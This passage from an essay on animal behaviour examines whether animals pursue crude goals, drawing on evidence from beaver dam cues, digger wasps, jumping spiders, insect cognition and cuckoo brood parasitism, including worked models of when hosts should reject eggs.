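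Wirgiliusz Żurowski doubted that the sound mattered even that much. He followed beavers reintroduced to two lake districts in Poland, visiting every site at least twice a year between 1974 and 1990. The beavers built 27 dams at 17 sites. At 16 of those sites, the water had moved so slowly that a person could not hear it until it ran over a dam. The lower Krutynia river had plenty of noisy obstacles, and willows, a favourite food, grew along its banks. But the river was already more than a metre deep, and he never found beavers building a dam there.

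At five sites the dams seemed to give the beavers safe access to new winter food. Two colonies along one forest brook had used up the trees around their ponds. Each then built another dam a few dozen metres downstream, and the new pools let them reach fresh trees. Żurowski concluded that beavers build mainly for safety and that they may use the sound only as a sign that a dam is damaged.

His observations are strong evidence that beavers don't need to hear running water before they build, but weaker evidence about what they respond to instead. Beavers may hear water that people cannot, and safety is a benefit of the dam, not the stimulus that prompts beavers to build it. A beaver that simply reacted to shallow water would build many of the same dams.

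*Analysis of Conditions Leading to the Regulation of Water Flow* (Hartman, 1975) also suggests that the sound of flowing water is not enough by itself to trigger building. Hartman kept a young beaver at an experimental pond and separated the flow of water from its sound. The beaver did not respond consistently to changes in water level, but it made great efforts to avoid flowing water. It also avoided the sound of flowing water and, more generally, changes in sound. Żurowski adds that it fled to a safer den when it heard the recordings and never built anything in response. The experiment used only one beaver in artificial surroundings, but Kennedy and colleagues point out that the evidence for the sound cue also comes mainly from captive beavers.

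Their own study used drones to photograph 20 wild colonies in Montana about once a week through the summer of 2018. Colonies began to clear trails, which they do before they build dams, when the stream's flow rate was within a narrow range. This timing may help them avoid building dams that the spring floods would wash away. The study's supplement reports that beavers also cleared trails closer to existing canals than chance would predict, but that the positions of new dams had no clear relation to canals. Jordan Kennedy, who led the work, remarks in Martinez Beavers' *Beavers go to Harvard* that the sound of running water can't be the whole explanation, because beavers would then be trying to dam Niagara.

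People who manage beavers have run a rough version of the silent-pipe experiment for years. To keep a pond from flooding a road or park, they lay a long perforated pipe through the dam, which drains water from the middle of the pond and muffles the sound. Sierra Club's *How to Baffle a Beaver* notes that the pipe also needs fencing at each end, or beavers plug it. Muffling the sound is therefore not enough to protect the pipe, either because some sound gets out or because beavers also find leaks in another way, perhaps by feeling the current.

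Where a beaver piles mud is therefore a good example of behaviour that serves a crude goal, since the sound of running water can lead the animal to pile mud where it does no good. The decision to dam a particular stream depends on more than that sound, and nobody has found an artificial stimulus that reproduces it.

### Digger wasps

A female digger wasp paralyses insects with her sting and stores them in a burrow as food for her larvae, so she has to find the burrow again after each hunt. Tinbergen showed how the bee-hunting wasp *Philanthus* does this. He laid a ring of pine cones around a nest, gave the owner time to learn it, and moved the ring a short distance while she was away. She came back to the middle of the ring instead of her nest, because she had learned the landmarks around the site she had chosen.

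The caterpillar-hunting wasp *Ammophila adriaansei* has a harder task, because she looks after several nests at once. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) describes how Gerard Baerends, who later made the dummy gull eggs, and his wife discovered this around 1940 by marking individual wasps. The wasp digs a burrow, brings one caterpillar, lays an egg, closes the entrance and turns to another nest. A day or more later she returns without prey, looks inside, and then brings one or two more caterpillars. After another inspection she brings three or more and seals the nest for good.

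The couple replaced the natural burrows with plaster ones, which let them count the caterpillars and change the number. The wasp adjusted her deliveries to the size of the larva and the amount of food left. One inspection could guide her deliveries to that nest for the rest of the day and even into the next, while she also worked on other nests. A target that depends on how much food a particular larva has left is much less crude than a red belly or a moving stick.

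Digger wasps are best known for their inflexibility. A *Sphex* wasp that has caught a cricket leaves it at the entrance to her burrow, goes in alone, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. In the familiar version of the story, she repeats this for as long as the experimenter keeps moving the cricket.

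Keijzer, a philosopher at Groningen, traced the story to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 that he had moved one wasp's cricket forty times and that she never changed her routine. The other wasps he tried in that colony did the same. But a few lines later Fabre described a second colony of the same species, where the wasps took the cricket straight in after two or three trials. At a third site, he could fool the wasps every time. He treated the flexible wasps as the exception. Fabre rejected evolution and believed that God had given each species fixed instincts, so the inflexible colonies fit his views better.

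George and Elizabeth Peckham, American entomologists who accepted Darwin's theory and looked for variation, repeated the test with an American species. On each of three occasions, their wasp abandoned the routine after a few repeats. Baerends tried the test with his *Ammophila*, and Walter Teschner tried it with that species and others in the 1950s. In the largest test, in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to 15 positions 2 to 8 cm from the entrance, in random order.

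| Tester | Wasp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis*, first colony | 40 repeats by one wasp, with no change |
| Fabre, 1879 | Same species, second colony | Took prey straight in after 2 or 3 repeats, some sooner than others |
| The Peckhams, 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea*, one wasp | Took prey straight in after roughly 4 to 7 repeats |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats before changing |
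| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than 3 or 4 repeats |
| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus*, 31 wasps | 12 repeated all 15 times, 10 took prey straight in, 5 gave up looking for it, 4 stopped for other reasons |

The loop exists, but most of the species tested can escape it, and individuals of the same species differ in whether they do. In Brockmann's study, slightly more wasps stayed in the loop to the end of the test than escaped. When she retested 14 of them, four stayed in the loop and five escaped.

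Going back into the burrow also has practical uses. Some wasps go in head first and turn around inside so that they come out facing the prey. A wasp that skips the visit has to learn to turn somewhere else. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey each time keeps it from getting stuck in the tunnel. Teschner watched one wasp face a natural version of the test. The wasp had dug her burrow on a steep slope, and her caterpillar slid away six times as she turned to grab it. The seventh time, she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the entrance, and braked it with her legs while she turned.

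The simple version of the wasp story reached philosophers and computer scientists because Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who had co-founded an aerospace company, left out the Peckhams' contrary result when he retold the story in a 1963 book on the brain. His source was probably *The Science of Life*, a popular survey that H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells published in 1931, since his book lists it as a reference and the wording is close. *The Science of Life* gave the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's forty repeats. Wooldridge also dropped Fabre's name, so his readers had no easy way to check the story, and he compared the wasp's behaviour to a set of computer subroutines.

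Dennett, the philosopher who recommended treating animals as if they had beliefs, quoted Wooldridge's passage in 1973 and returned to it for 30 years. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted it in *Scientific American* in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent. Textbooks and philosophy papers then repeated the story. Keijzer has noted that writers now often use it to show how badly people underestimated insects.

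Even if every wasp repeated herself forever, the story would be poor evidence that an animal can pursue crude ends by skilled means. The cricket is real and the burrow is her own, so nothing has fooled her about what she is pursuing. The experiment tests her means, specifically whether she can reorder the steps she takes. Tinbergen's scented stick, which the wasp *Philanthus* seized as if it were a honeybee, is much less famous but bears more directly on a wasp's ends.

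### Jumping spiders

*Portia*, the spider-hunting spider that reached hidden prey by first walking away from it, can also adapt its hunting method to unfamiliar prey. It steps onto another spider's web and plucks the silk, imitating a trapped insect or some other small disturbance. Robert Jackson and Stimson Wilcox reported in 1993 that *Portia* finds the right signal by trial and error. It tries many signals and repeats any that brings the resident spider closer. If the resident stops responding, *Portia* starts varying its signals again. This procedure can work on almost any web spider, whereas an innate set of signals would work only on the kinds of prey that *Portia*'s ancestors met often.

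The prey at the end of *Portia*'s detours was a lure made from a dead spider. This shows only a mild separation between means and end, because a mounted spider keeps nearly every visible feature of a live one. Being fooled by it does not show that *Portia*'s goal is crude.

In a study published in 2012, Ximena Nelson and Jackson ran a stricter test on another jumping spider, *Evarcha culicivora*, which lives around Lake Victoria in East Africa. It cannot pierce skin, but it gets vertebrate blood by eating mosquitoes, preferring females that have just fed. Nelson and Jackson made lures by joining the head and thorax of one dead mosquito to the abdomen of another. The spiders were drawn to a swollen red abdomen. They also used the antennae, which are thin in females and feathery in males, to tell apart two lures that both looked full of blood.

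A lure with the right parts still attracts *Evarcha*, as a red-bellied model attracts a stickleback. But the spider checks more than one feature and uses smell as well as sight, so despite its tiny brain it has a more demanding target than a male stickleback defending its territory. This is a small problem for the refinement view, at least if we measure an animal's capability by brain size, but less of one if we measure it by eyesight, since jumping spiders see fine detail exceptionally well for their size.

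### More flexible insects

Two reviews since 2018 argue that insects in general have more flexible means than the *Sphex* story led people to expect. *Cognitive Aspects of Comb-Building in the Honeybee?* (Gallo and Chittka, 2018) examines the hexagonal wax comb, which seems purely instinctive. Its regular pattern comes very close to providing the most storage for the least wax. But bees have to learn part of the technique. When researchers raised bees in round plastic cells and kept them away from normal comb, the bees still built hexagons as adults, but the cells varied in size and had irregular bases. Bees with access to normal comb or to experienced workers built properly.

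The most striking evidence in that review comes from the Swiss naturalist François Huber, who two centuries ago replaced parts of a hive with glass, which bees avoid attaching comb to. Bees normally hang their comb from the ceiling and build downwards. When the ceiling was glass, they built upwards from the floor. When the floor and ceiling were both glass, they built sideways from a wall. Huber then placed glass in front of the wall that a growing comb was heading for, and the bees changed direction before they reached it and joined the comb to the nearest wooden surface.

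Gallo and Chittka think this may involve planning, though they want further experiments before anyone relies on that explanation. A fixed chain of movements seems unlikely to produce these results, since no wild colony would ever have met a glass ceiling. A set of simple rules might produce them if one rule made bees steer away from smooth surfaces they could detect at a distance.

The other review, *Social cognition in insects* (Chittka and Rossi, 2022), covers what insects know about one another. Some paper wasps recognise the faces of individual nestmates. If a wasp watches through a clear partition while two strangers fight, she is later less aggressive towards the one that fought harder. Watching the fight does not change how she treats strangers she has not watched.

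These wasps may also be able to reason about rank. Experimenters trained them on five colours, A to E, presented in neighbouring pairs. In each pair, the colour with the later letter came with an electric shock. They then offered B and D together for the first time. Each had been the safe choice in one pair and the dangerous choice in another, so a simple tally would not favour either. The wasps tended to choose B, as they would if they had arranged the colours in order. Chittka and Rossi acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

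These findings of greater capability in insects strengthen the case for independence only if the insects' ends stay crude, and the new studies seldom test whether they do. Huber's bees wanted a surface to build on, but nobody removed the features of wood one by one to find out what the bees would accept as a wall. Bumblebees can learn a simple form of tool use by watching a skilled nestmate, but they do it for sugar water, so in that case improved means serve the same end as before.

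Paper wasps are different because their memory for faces makes a less crude goal possible. A wasp with this memory can aim to attack only the rivals she has reason to think she can beat, rather than any rival. Chittka and Rossi report that wasps kept alone in early adult life never learn to recognise faces, so the same species can presumably develop with either goal.

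## How cuckoos exploit parental care, and why many hosts accept it

A beaver that could tell a loudspeaker from a leaking dam would leave no more descendants than its neighbours, because few wild beavers ever meet a loudspeaker. By contrast, in some places and years cuckoos lay in one in five reed warbler nests, and a pair that raises a cuckoo raises none of its own young from that nest. If natural selection refines crude goals anywhere, it should do so in cuckoo hosts, and it has done so in some host species.

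### The cuckoo's method

A female common cuckoo lays about eight eggs in a season, one per nest. According to Davies, she arrives in the late afternoon, while the hosts are still laying their clutch. She removes one of their eggs, lays her own in its place and leaves, all in under ten seconds.

Davies and Michael Brooke worked out why cuckoos follow this routine by putting model eggs into reed warbler nests and varying the details. The warblers were more likely to reject an egg that looked unlike theirs. They were also more likely to reject a good imitation if it appeared at dawn, when warblers lay, than in the afternoon, when they are often away. They rejected every imitation that appeared before they had started laying, and they were more likely to reject an egg if they had seen a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. The cuckoo's timing, speed and egg colour therefore each make rejection less likely.

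The female cuckoo's call may also help her by drawing hosts off the nest. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior*, played recordings to two populations of Oriental reed warblers. The warblers left their nests more often when they heard a female cuckoo than when they heard a male cuckoo or a dove. One hypothesis is that the female's call imitates a sparrowhawk, which preys on adult warblers. If so, cuckoos exploit their hosts' fear of hawks as well as their parental care.

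The cuckoo's egg needs a day less incubation than the hosts' eggs, so it usually hatches first. When the chick is only a few hours old, still naked and blind, it pushes the hosts' eggs and any chicks out of the nest.

### How one chick gets a whole brood's food

Reed warblers will accept almost any chick that an experimenter puts in their nest, so a cuckoo chick can stay there without any special trick. But it needs about as much food as a whole brood of warblers, and getting that much does take a trick.

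In 1998, Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble tested whether parents bring more food to a chick just because it is bigger. They replaced each warbler brood with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo. The warblers fed it, but no faster than they would have fed a single chick of their own.

A cuckoo chick makes a very rapid "si-si-si-si" call that a thrush chick lacks. A lone cuckoo calls 5.6 times a second, compared with roughly once for a lone blackbird or thrush chick, about 0.3 times for one reed warbler chick and about 3.6 times for a whole reed warbler brood. The experimenters put a loudspeaker beside the nests with blackbird and thrush chicks. When it played the calls of either a cuckoo or a reed warbler brood, the warblers brought as much food as they would bring to a cuckoo. To check that extra noise alone was not responsible, the experimenters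 also played recordings at ordinary warbler nests. The calls of a cuckoo or a brood increased feeding there, but those of one warbler chick did not.

The same three biologists then studied how parents decide how much food to bring. Kilner measured how begging changed with a chick's hunger, and she and Davies counted the parents' feeding visits. Their results, published in 1999, showed that parents respond to both the area of open mouth they see and the rate of calling they hear. Together these signals indicate the chicks' need more accurately than either does alone. A cuckoo chick has only one mouth to show, so it compensates by calling faster. Kilner told Sridhar (2017), in *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*, that the team had wondered whether cuckoo chicks had a special trick, but "they just tap into the existing rules".

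Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, a related parasite, also has too few mouths to show its hosts, so its chick displays bare patches of wing skin that resemble the gapes of other nestlings. These false mouths, like the other parasite's added sound, suggest that the hosts of both species add up cues much as Tinbergen's butterflies did.

The rule works well when warblers raise their own young, because more chicks, or hungrier ones, mean more open mouths and more calling, so the parents bring roughly what the brood needs. Warbler chicks could presumably exploit the rule too by calling faster, and biologists disagree about why they don't. *Manipulative begging by parasitic cuckoo nestlings and paradoxical host behaviour* is an exchange of letters in which Arnon Lotem and Tomas Redondo give different explanations. Lotem argues that a chick in a brood of four would do all the extra calling but get only part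 of the extra food, whereas a cuckoo gets all of it. Redondo puts more weight on kinship, since a greedy warbler chick harms brothers and sisters that share its genes. He cites the great spotted cuckoo, which grows up alongside magpie chicks of similar size. The magpies beg in proportion to their hunger, while the cuckoo begs much more, whether hungry or not. Lotem accepts that his explanation doesn't work for nests that a parasite shares with the hosts' young.

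### Is the chick a supernormal stimulus?

Whether the cuckoo chick is a supernormal stimulus, as many accounts describe it, depends on the comparison. It gets far more food than one warbler chick but only about as much as an average brood, and warblers can work harder than that for a while if an experimenter enlarges their brood. Davies suggests that a cuckoo that drove its hosts harder would be relying on a feeding rate they could not keep up. The chick therefore imitates an ordinary brood, with an exaggerated call to compensate for its weak visual display. Redondo thinks it matters little whether the chick is supernormal, because it exploits a useful parental rule either way.

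The evidence for supernormal stimuli is weaker for parasites that share the nest. The brown-headed cowbird of North America lays in the nests of many species, and its chick usually grows up with the hosts' own. Lichtenstein and Sealy (1998) studied cowbirds in yellow warbler nests and concluded that competition between nestlings, rather than a supernormal stimulus, explained the cowbird's success. A larger chick can get more of the food the hosts bring without making them respond unusually strongly. Lichtenstein and Dearborn (2004) raise another possibility, that parasites beg intensely because they need more food. Testing this requires comparing parasite and host chicks that are equally hungry, and only a few studies had done so. Dearborn and Lichtenstein (2002) nevertheless give a reason to expect some exaggeration, since a parasite has no relatives in the nest for its begging to harm.

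Kilner and her colleagues later found that the host's chicks help a cowbird chick by attracting more food to the nest, which may be why the cowbird does not throw them out. But the common cuckoo is so much larger than its hosts that a cuckoo chick would probably starve if it had to share with the host's chicks.

The cuckoo's begging call does not increase feeding in every bird. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played recordings of cuckoo and swallow calls for an hour at a time beside the nests of barn swallows, which are only occasional hosts, while the swallows' own chicks were in the nest. They expected the cuckoo calls to increase feeding, but males brought food less often than when the speaker was silent. Females also fed less when they heard cuckoos raised by Oriental reed warblers. The test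 had weaknesses: the cuckoo recordings were quieter than the swallow recordings, and even the swallow calls did not reliably increase feeding. Still, a call that increased feeding in any parent bird should have done better, so the cuckoo's call seems to suit the feeding rules of particular hosts.

### The arms race over eggs

Hosts are much stricter about eggs than their tolerance of cuckoo chicks would suggest, and there is good evidence that this strictness evolved because of cuckoos. Small birds that cuckoos cannot use as hosts, because they nest in holes a cuckoo cannot enter or feed their young on seeds, seldom reject odd eggs. Cuckoos have evolved in turn. Each female tends to specialise in one host species, and European cuckoos lay at least fifteen types of egg, which match the hosts' eggs best where the hosts are choosy. Biologists call this an arms race because each side's improvement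 favours further improvement in the other. Developers who retrain an AI system after each failure may be in a comparable race.

A parasite's egg may work better if it differs slightly from the host's eggs than if it copies them exactly. Baerends and Drent found that herring gulls preferred a model egg slightly larger and more finely speckled than their own. Davies notes that cuckoo eggs tend to differ from their hosts' eggs in the same two ways.

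The hosts of the cuckoo finch, an African brood parasite, are some of the most discriminating at telling a parasite's eggs from their own. Yan, Wang and Liang (2025), in *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, summarise work by Spottiswoode and Stevens, who modelled how the eggs look to a bird. Whether a host rejected an egg depended on its colour, the spread and size of its markings, and how far one size of marking dominated. These were also the traits in which the parasite's eggs differed most from the hosts'. A dummy egg would have to roughly match the host's own eggs on all of them, so "an egg like mine" is a much less crude target than a stickleback's red belly.

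For their own experiment, Yan and colleagues replaced an egg in an Oriental reed warbler's nest with a plain white budgerigar egg, a budgerigar egg with painted spots or another reed warbler's egg. In some nests, they instead added the egg before the owner had laid any. The table gives the number of nests in which the owners rejected the foreign egg.

| Egg added | Before laying | One host egg laid | Several host eggs laid |
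|---|---|---|---|
| Plain budgerigar egg | 12 of 12 | 10 of 10 | 13 of 15 |
| Spotted budgerigar egg | 10 of 12 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 15 |
| Another reed warbler's egg | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A bird with an empty nest has no other eggs for comparison, so these warblers must carry some standard in memory, whether learned or inherited. The standard seems to be any reed warbler's egg rather than the bird's own, since no bird rejected a neighbour's egg.

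Hosts can also be too suspicious. The Daurian redstart, a small Asian songbird that cuckoos often parasitise, nests in holes and on ledges, where an egg can end up beside the nest. In *Egg Retrieval as a Cognitive Indicator in Cuckoo Hosts* (2025), Zhong, Wan and colleagues placed eggs two or three centimetres outside the nest cup. A greylag goose would have rolled them in. The redstarts retrieved another redstart's egg in only 6 of 33 nests, ignored it in 20 and rejected it in 7. They never retrieved budgerigar eggs or white model eggs, and they rejected most of them. A redstart might therefore reject her own egg as a parasite's if it rolled out of the cup.

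A host that recognises a foreign egg does not always reject it. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Egg‐Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host*, filmed redstarts after adding a model cuckoo egg to the nest. They took pecking at the model as a sign of recognition, because redstarts never pecked at their own eggs. The female pecked the model in 70 of 96 trials, and females that inspected the clutch more were more likely to peck it. Inspection did not predict whether the egg later disappeared, but this result is somewhat uncertain because the paper's counts of ejected eggs are inconsistent. An earlier study that they cite gives stronger evidence, since every female that recognised the foreign egg ejected it when the risk of parasitism was high, but half kept it when there was no risk.

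### When it pays to reject an egg

Tolerating a suspicious egg can be sensible if rejecting it is risky. Let p be the probability that a nest contains a cuckoo's egg. Let B be the average benefit of rejecting an egg when the nest does contain one, and C the average cost of the same policy when it does not, both in numbers of the host's own young. Rejection pays if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

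pB > (1 − p)C

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives pB > C − pC. Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and so

p > C / (B + C)

If B is 3 and C is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/3.5, or about 14%. A host should then accept suspicious eggs where cuckoos parasitise one nest in ten and reject them where cuckoos parasitise one in five. If C, the loss from a mistake, is only 0.1, the threshold falls to about 3%.

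Davies and his colleagues estimated these quantities for reed warblers facing a cuckoo egg that resembles their own. A bird that tries to reject the egg picks the wrong one 30% of the time, and then the cuckoo hatches and the warblers raise none of their own young. The other 70% of the time, it removes the right egg but breaks an average of half an egg of its own, which leaves 2.5. Trying to reject the egg therefore leaves the warblers with an average of 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs. In a nest with no cuckoo egg, mistaken rejections reduce the average clutch from 4 to 3.6.

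| Nest | Accept all eggs | Reject suspicious eggs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a cuckoo egg | 0 | 1.75 | B = 1.75 |
| Without a cuckoo egg | 4 | 3.6 | C = 0.4 |

The threshold is therefore 0.4/2.15, or about 19%. Cuckoos parasitised 22% of the nests at the team's fenland sites in 1985, 9% in 1986 and about 6% across Britain. In most places, then, warblers should accept a good imitation, and they accepted 97% of the well-matched models and 81% of real cuckoo eggs. Placing a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, which ought to raise a warbler's estimate of p, raised rejection of the models to 56%.

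The 19% threshold depends heavily on Davies and his colleagues' assumption that warblers make mistakes in 30% of nests without a cuckoo egg, as they do in nests with one. If the true figure were 5%, C would be about 0.06 and the threshold about 3%, and most British reed warblers would be accepting too many eggs. We can be more confident in the prediction that rejection should rise and fall with the risk of parasitism. At Wicken Fen in eastern England, parasitism fell from 22% in 1985 to between 2% and 6% in the mid-1990s. Over the same period, warblers went from rejecting a badly matched model egg in 75% of nests to rejecting it in 25%. This drop is too fast for genetic change, so individual warblers probably adjust to the local risk.

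Mistakes arise because a bird's own eggs vary. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* describes the resulting dilemma, in which a warbler with too strict a standard loses its own eggs and one with too lax a standard accepts any cuckoo's. Experience helps birds tell the eggs apart. Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1995), in *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution*, studied great reed warblers in Japan, which rejected 61.5% of cuckoo eggs. Almost all the birds (94%) could reject an egg that looked very different from their own, so the population was not a mix of birds with and without the ability. Acceptance was more common in the middle of the season, when more of the breeding females are young. Young females also lay more variable clutches. Moskát, Bán and Hauber (2014), in *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs*, likewise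 found that first-time breeders accepted foreign eggs and older birds discriminated.

The figures from Japan suggest why young birds hold back from rejecting eggs. Successful nests fledged about 3 young after the cuckoo's egg had gone, compared with 3.9 in undisturbed nests, so a pair that loses an egg raises about 0.9 fewer fledglings. Suppose a novice would always throw out one of her own eggs when there was no cuckoo egg in the nest. With B at 3 and C at 0.9, she should reject only if p exceeded 23%, and cuckoos parasitised between 8% and 21% of nests there, depending on the year. An experienced bird ejects one of her own eggs in at most 14% of nests without a cuckoo egg, so her threshold would be about 4%, below the rate in every year of the study. This rough calculation leaves out failed nests, but it shows how the same rule can favour tolerance for a novice and rejection for an experienced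 bird.

### Why hosts learn to recognise eggs but not chicks

The rule for eggs does not explain why a warbler that rejects a slightly odd egg goes on to feed a huge cuckoo chick. Hosts also still notice odd eggs once they have young to feed. *Oriental reed warblers retain strong egg recognition abilities during the nestling stage* reports that the warblers rejected about 82% of model eggs during that stage, roughly the same share as during incubation.

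Lotem argued in *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts* (1993) that a host can do better by not learning what its chicks look like. Suppose a warbler learned to recognise its chicks from its first brood, as it seems to learn to recognise its eggs from its first clutch. If a cuckoo had laid in that nest, the cuckoo's chick would be the only one there. The warbler would learn that its young look like cuckoos, and would reject its own chicks for the rest of its life.

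A simplified version shows how severe the problem is. Let V be the value of a normal brood, and let s be what a host saves by abandoning a cuckoo chick. With probability p the first nest contains a cuckoo and the host learns the wrong lesson. It then loses V in each later nest without a cuckoo, which is a fraction 1 − p of them. With probability 1 − p the host learns correctly, and it saves s in the fraction p of later nests that do contain a cuckoo. Learning pays if

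(1 − p)ps > p(1 − p)V

Both sides contain p(1 − p), so the condition reduces to s > V. Learning therefore benefits the warblers only if abandoning a cuckoo chick saves more than a whole brood is worth, however common cuckoos are. The cuckoo has already thrown out the warblers' own eggs, so abandoning it saves only effort and perhaps time for another attempt. Feeding whatever is in the nest is therefore the better rule.

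Eggs are different because a parasitised clutch still contains the host's own eggs. A bird that learns from a first clutch containing a cuckoo egg will accept cuckoo eggs later but will not reject its own. Learning correctly also helps more at this stage, since a host that removes a cuckoo egg in time can save most of its brood. Learning is also safer when parasites grow up beside the hosts' chicks, because a first brood then usually includes the hosts' own young. Biologists have most often found in these nests that hosts discriminate between chicks and that parasite chicks mimic the hosts' young.

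One of Lotem's own experiments casts some doubt on how harmful a wrong lesson would be. In the study in Japan, he and his colleagues replaced each egg with one painted brown soon after a warbler laid it, until the nest held only brown eggs. Young females that incubated the brown clutch also accepted their own egg when the experimenters gave it back. On the simplest account of learning, they should have rejected it, because they had seen only brown eggs. They may have glimpsed their eggs before the swap, or they may inherit a bias towards eggs of roughly the right kind. If warblers had a similar bias about chicks, one that first raised a cuckoo might still accept its own young later, and the loss from learning would be much smaller than V.

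### Hosts that reject cuckoo chicks

Lotem's argument rules out only one kind of defence, in which a host learns from the chicks it raises. Kilner and Naomi Langmore found that some Australian hosts do reject cuckoo chicks, which Kilner calls "a complete shock at the time". The best-studied of these hosts is the superb fairy-wren, a small songbird that deserts some bronze-cuckoo chicks. Fairy-wrens seem to judge a chick partly by its begging calls. They are the usual host of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, whose chicks sound like fairy-wren chicks soon after hatching. If experimenters move one of these cuckoo chicks to the nest of a buff-rumped thornbill, its calls gradually change to match those of young thornbills, according to *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds*.

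Fairy-wrens are almost the reverse of reed warblers. They reject some cuckoo chicks, but *Thicker eggshells are not predicted by host egg ejection behaviour* classes them as egg acceptors because they ejected only 10.6% of poorly matched model eggs. Their domed nests are dark, which makes eggs hard to inspect. How demanding a host's target is at each stage may depend partly on which cues the host can get.

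The fan-tailed gerygone goes further and throws cuckoo chicks out of its nest. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* argues that the bird compares each chick with an internal standard. It can't just remove the odd one out, because a parasitised nest usually holds one host chick and one cuckoo chick, and gerygone chicks themselves come in two very different forms. Sometimes the parents eject the cuckoo before any of their own chicks have hatched. This can save their own young, so in those nests s is much closer to V than it is for reed warblers.

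People may also have underestimated hosts by judging likeness with human eyes. *Ejecting chick cheats* points out that birds see ultraviolet and may attend to one feature people miss while ignoring others people find striking. Some hosts, for example, judge an egg only by its blunt end. A host can therefore use a simple test that happens to be hard to pass.

Reed warblers can defend themselves against cuckoos by deserting the chick, although Davies wrote in 1999 that hosts of the common cuckoo never reject its chick. In a Czech population, warblers deserted 9 of 57 cuckoo chicks. Grim (2006), in *Experimental evidence for chick discrimination without recognition in a brood parasite host*, investigated why. Reed warbler chicks normally leave the nest after 11 or 12 days, while cuckoos stay for 17 to 21. The parents might desert because the longer care exhausts them, because there is only one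 chick, or because they stop feeding after a set time.

Grim swapped broods of different ages between nests to distinguish between these explanations. Some parents received younger chicks than the ones they had been feeding, so they had to keep feeding for several days longer than usual. Others received older chicks and could stop early. He did this with broods of four and with single chicks, which need much less food than four.

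Parents deserted 6 of the 27 nests with prolonged care and none of the other 78. Three of the deserted nests held four chicks and three held one, so neither exhaustion nor the number of chicks can easily explain the result. All six desertions are consistent with a time limit on care, though six is a small number. A hormone that keeps birds in a parental state and then declines might set that limit.

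A parent with this rule doesn't need to know what a cuckoo looks like. Grim argues that cuckoos can't easily evolve a way around it, because their feet are too weak for them to leave the nest before about 16 days. A pair that deserts at two weeks saves about a month of further work. *A recognition-free mechanism for reliable rejection of brood parasites* (2007) calls such a rule reliable. It is safe for the warblers' own broods, none of which they deserted at the normal age. But they also failed to desert about five cuckoos in six, perhaps because parents vary in how long they will keep caring for a brood.

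The time limit is a problem for the refinement view because the rule "feed whatever is in the nest, for up to two weeks" defeats some cuckoos, though it is barely more detailed than "feed whatever is in the nest".

### Evolutionary lag or equilibrium

Hosts may accept parasites for two general reasons. One is evolutionary lag, meaning that the hosts would do better to reject, but selection has not had enough time or the right genetic variation. In that case their crude behavior is a passing stage. The other is equilibrium, meaning that acceptance is already the best available policy given the harm that errors would do, so the crude behavior can last indefinitely.

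The dunnock, one of the cuckoo's favourite hosts in Britain, is a good candidate for lag. Its own eggs are plain bright blue, yet it accepts the cuckoo's pale brown, densely spotted eggs. Telling the two apart should be easy, so C should be close to zero and rejection should benefit the host at almost any rate of parasitism. Cuckoos also parasitise dunnocks about as often as hosts that do reject.

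Cowbirds provide stronger evidence. They have spread across North America over the past two hundred years as people cleared the forests, and have met many new hosts. Hosoi and Rothstein compared birds of grassland and scrub, which have long lived with cowbirds, with forest birds that met them recently. The old hosts rejected more eggs, even after allowing for how much harm a cowbird does to each species. Among the old hosts, species that lose more young to cowbirds also rejected more eggs. The new hosts showed no such relationship, as one would expect if they had not yet had time to adapt.

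Equilibrium explains other cases better. Nearly all the great reed warblers in Japan could reject eggs, so they did not lack the right genes. Some cowbird hosts have bills too small to remove the parasite's thick-shelled egg, so they could reject it only by abandoning the whole nest, along with any of their own young they might still raise. In a model by Takasu, hosts at equilibrium can even look as if they are lagging. As some host species evolve rejection, cowbirds become rarer, and parasitism of the remaining species may fall below the rate at which rejection would benefit them.

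Parasites may also punish hosts that resist. There is experimental evidence that great spotted cuckoos destroy the broods of magpies that do. A magpie can raise some of its own young alongside a cuckoo, so it may do better to accept the parasite. If so, its acceptance is little evidence of what it can or can't recognise. Punishment is a poor explanation for acceptance by the common cuckoo's hosts, because they lose all their own young if they accept. In Japan, Lotem and colleagues found no sign that cuckoos came back to destroy nests from which their egg had gone.

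Davies expects a mixture of equilibrium and lag, which seems right. It is still unclear why reed warblers accept cuckoo chicks. Kilner said in 2016 that biologists did not know exactly why these warblers don't reject the chick as some Australian hosts do. Lotem's argument favours equilibrium. Grim suspects that lag plays a part in the population he studies, which cuckoos have probably parasitised for only a short time.

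A reed warbler is selective about the eggs it accepts but not about the chicks it feeds, and it uses the same brain for both. That fits the independence view, although it leaves open whether host species with larger brains reject more eggs. A host that rejects an egg by mistake usually loses one egg, while a host that learns wrongly what its chicks look like could lose every later brood. This difference in risk explains much of why the same species rejects eggs but accepts chicks. The dunnock and the new cowbird hosts suggest that some differences between species depend on how long each has been exposed to parasites. Skill at finding insects and feeding young does not seem to make up for either the risk of error or a short history with parasites.

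## Crude goal or mistaken recognition?

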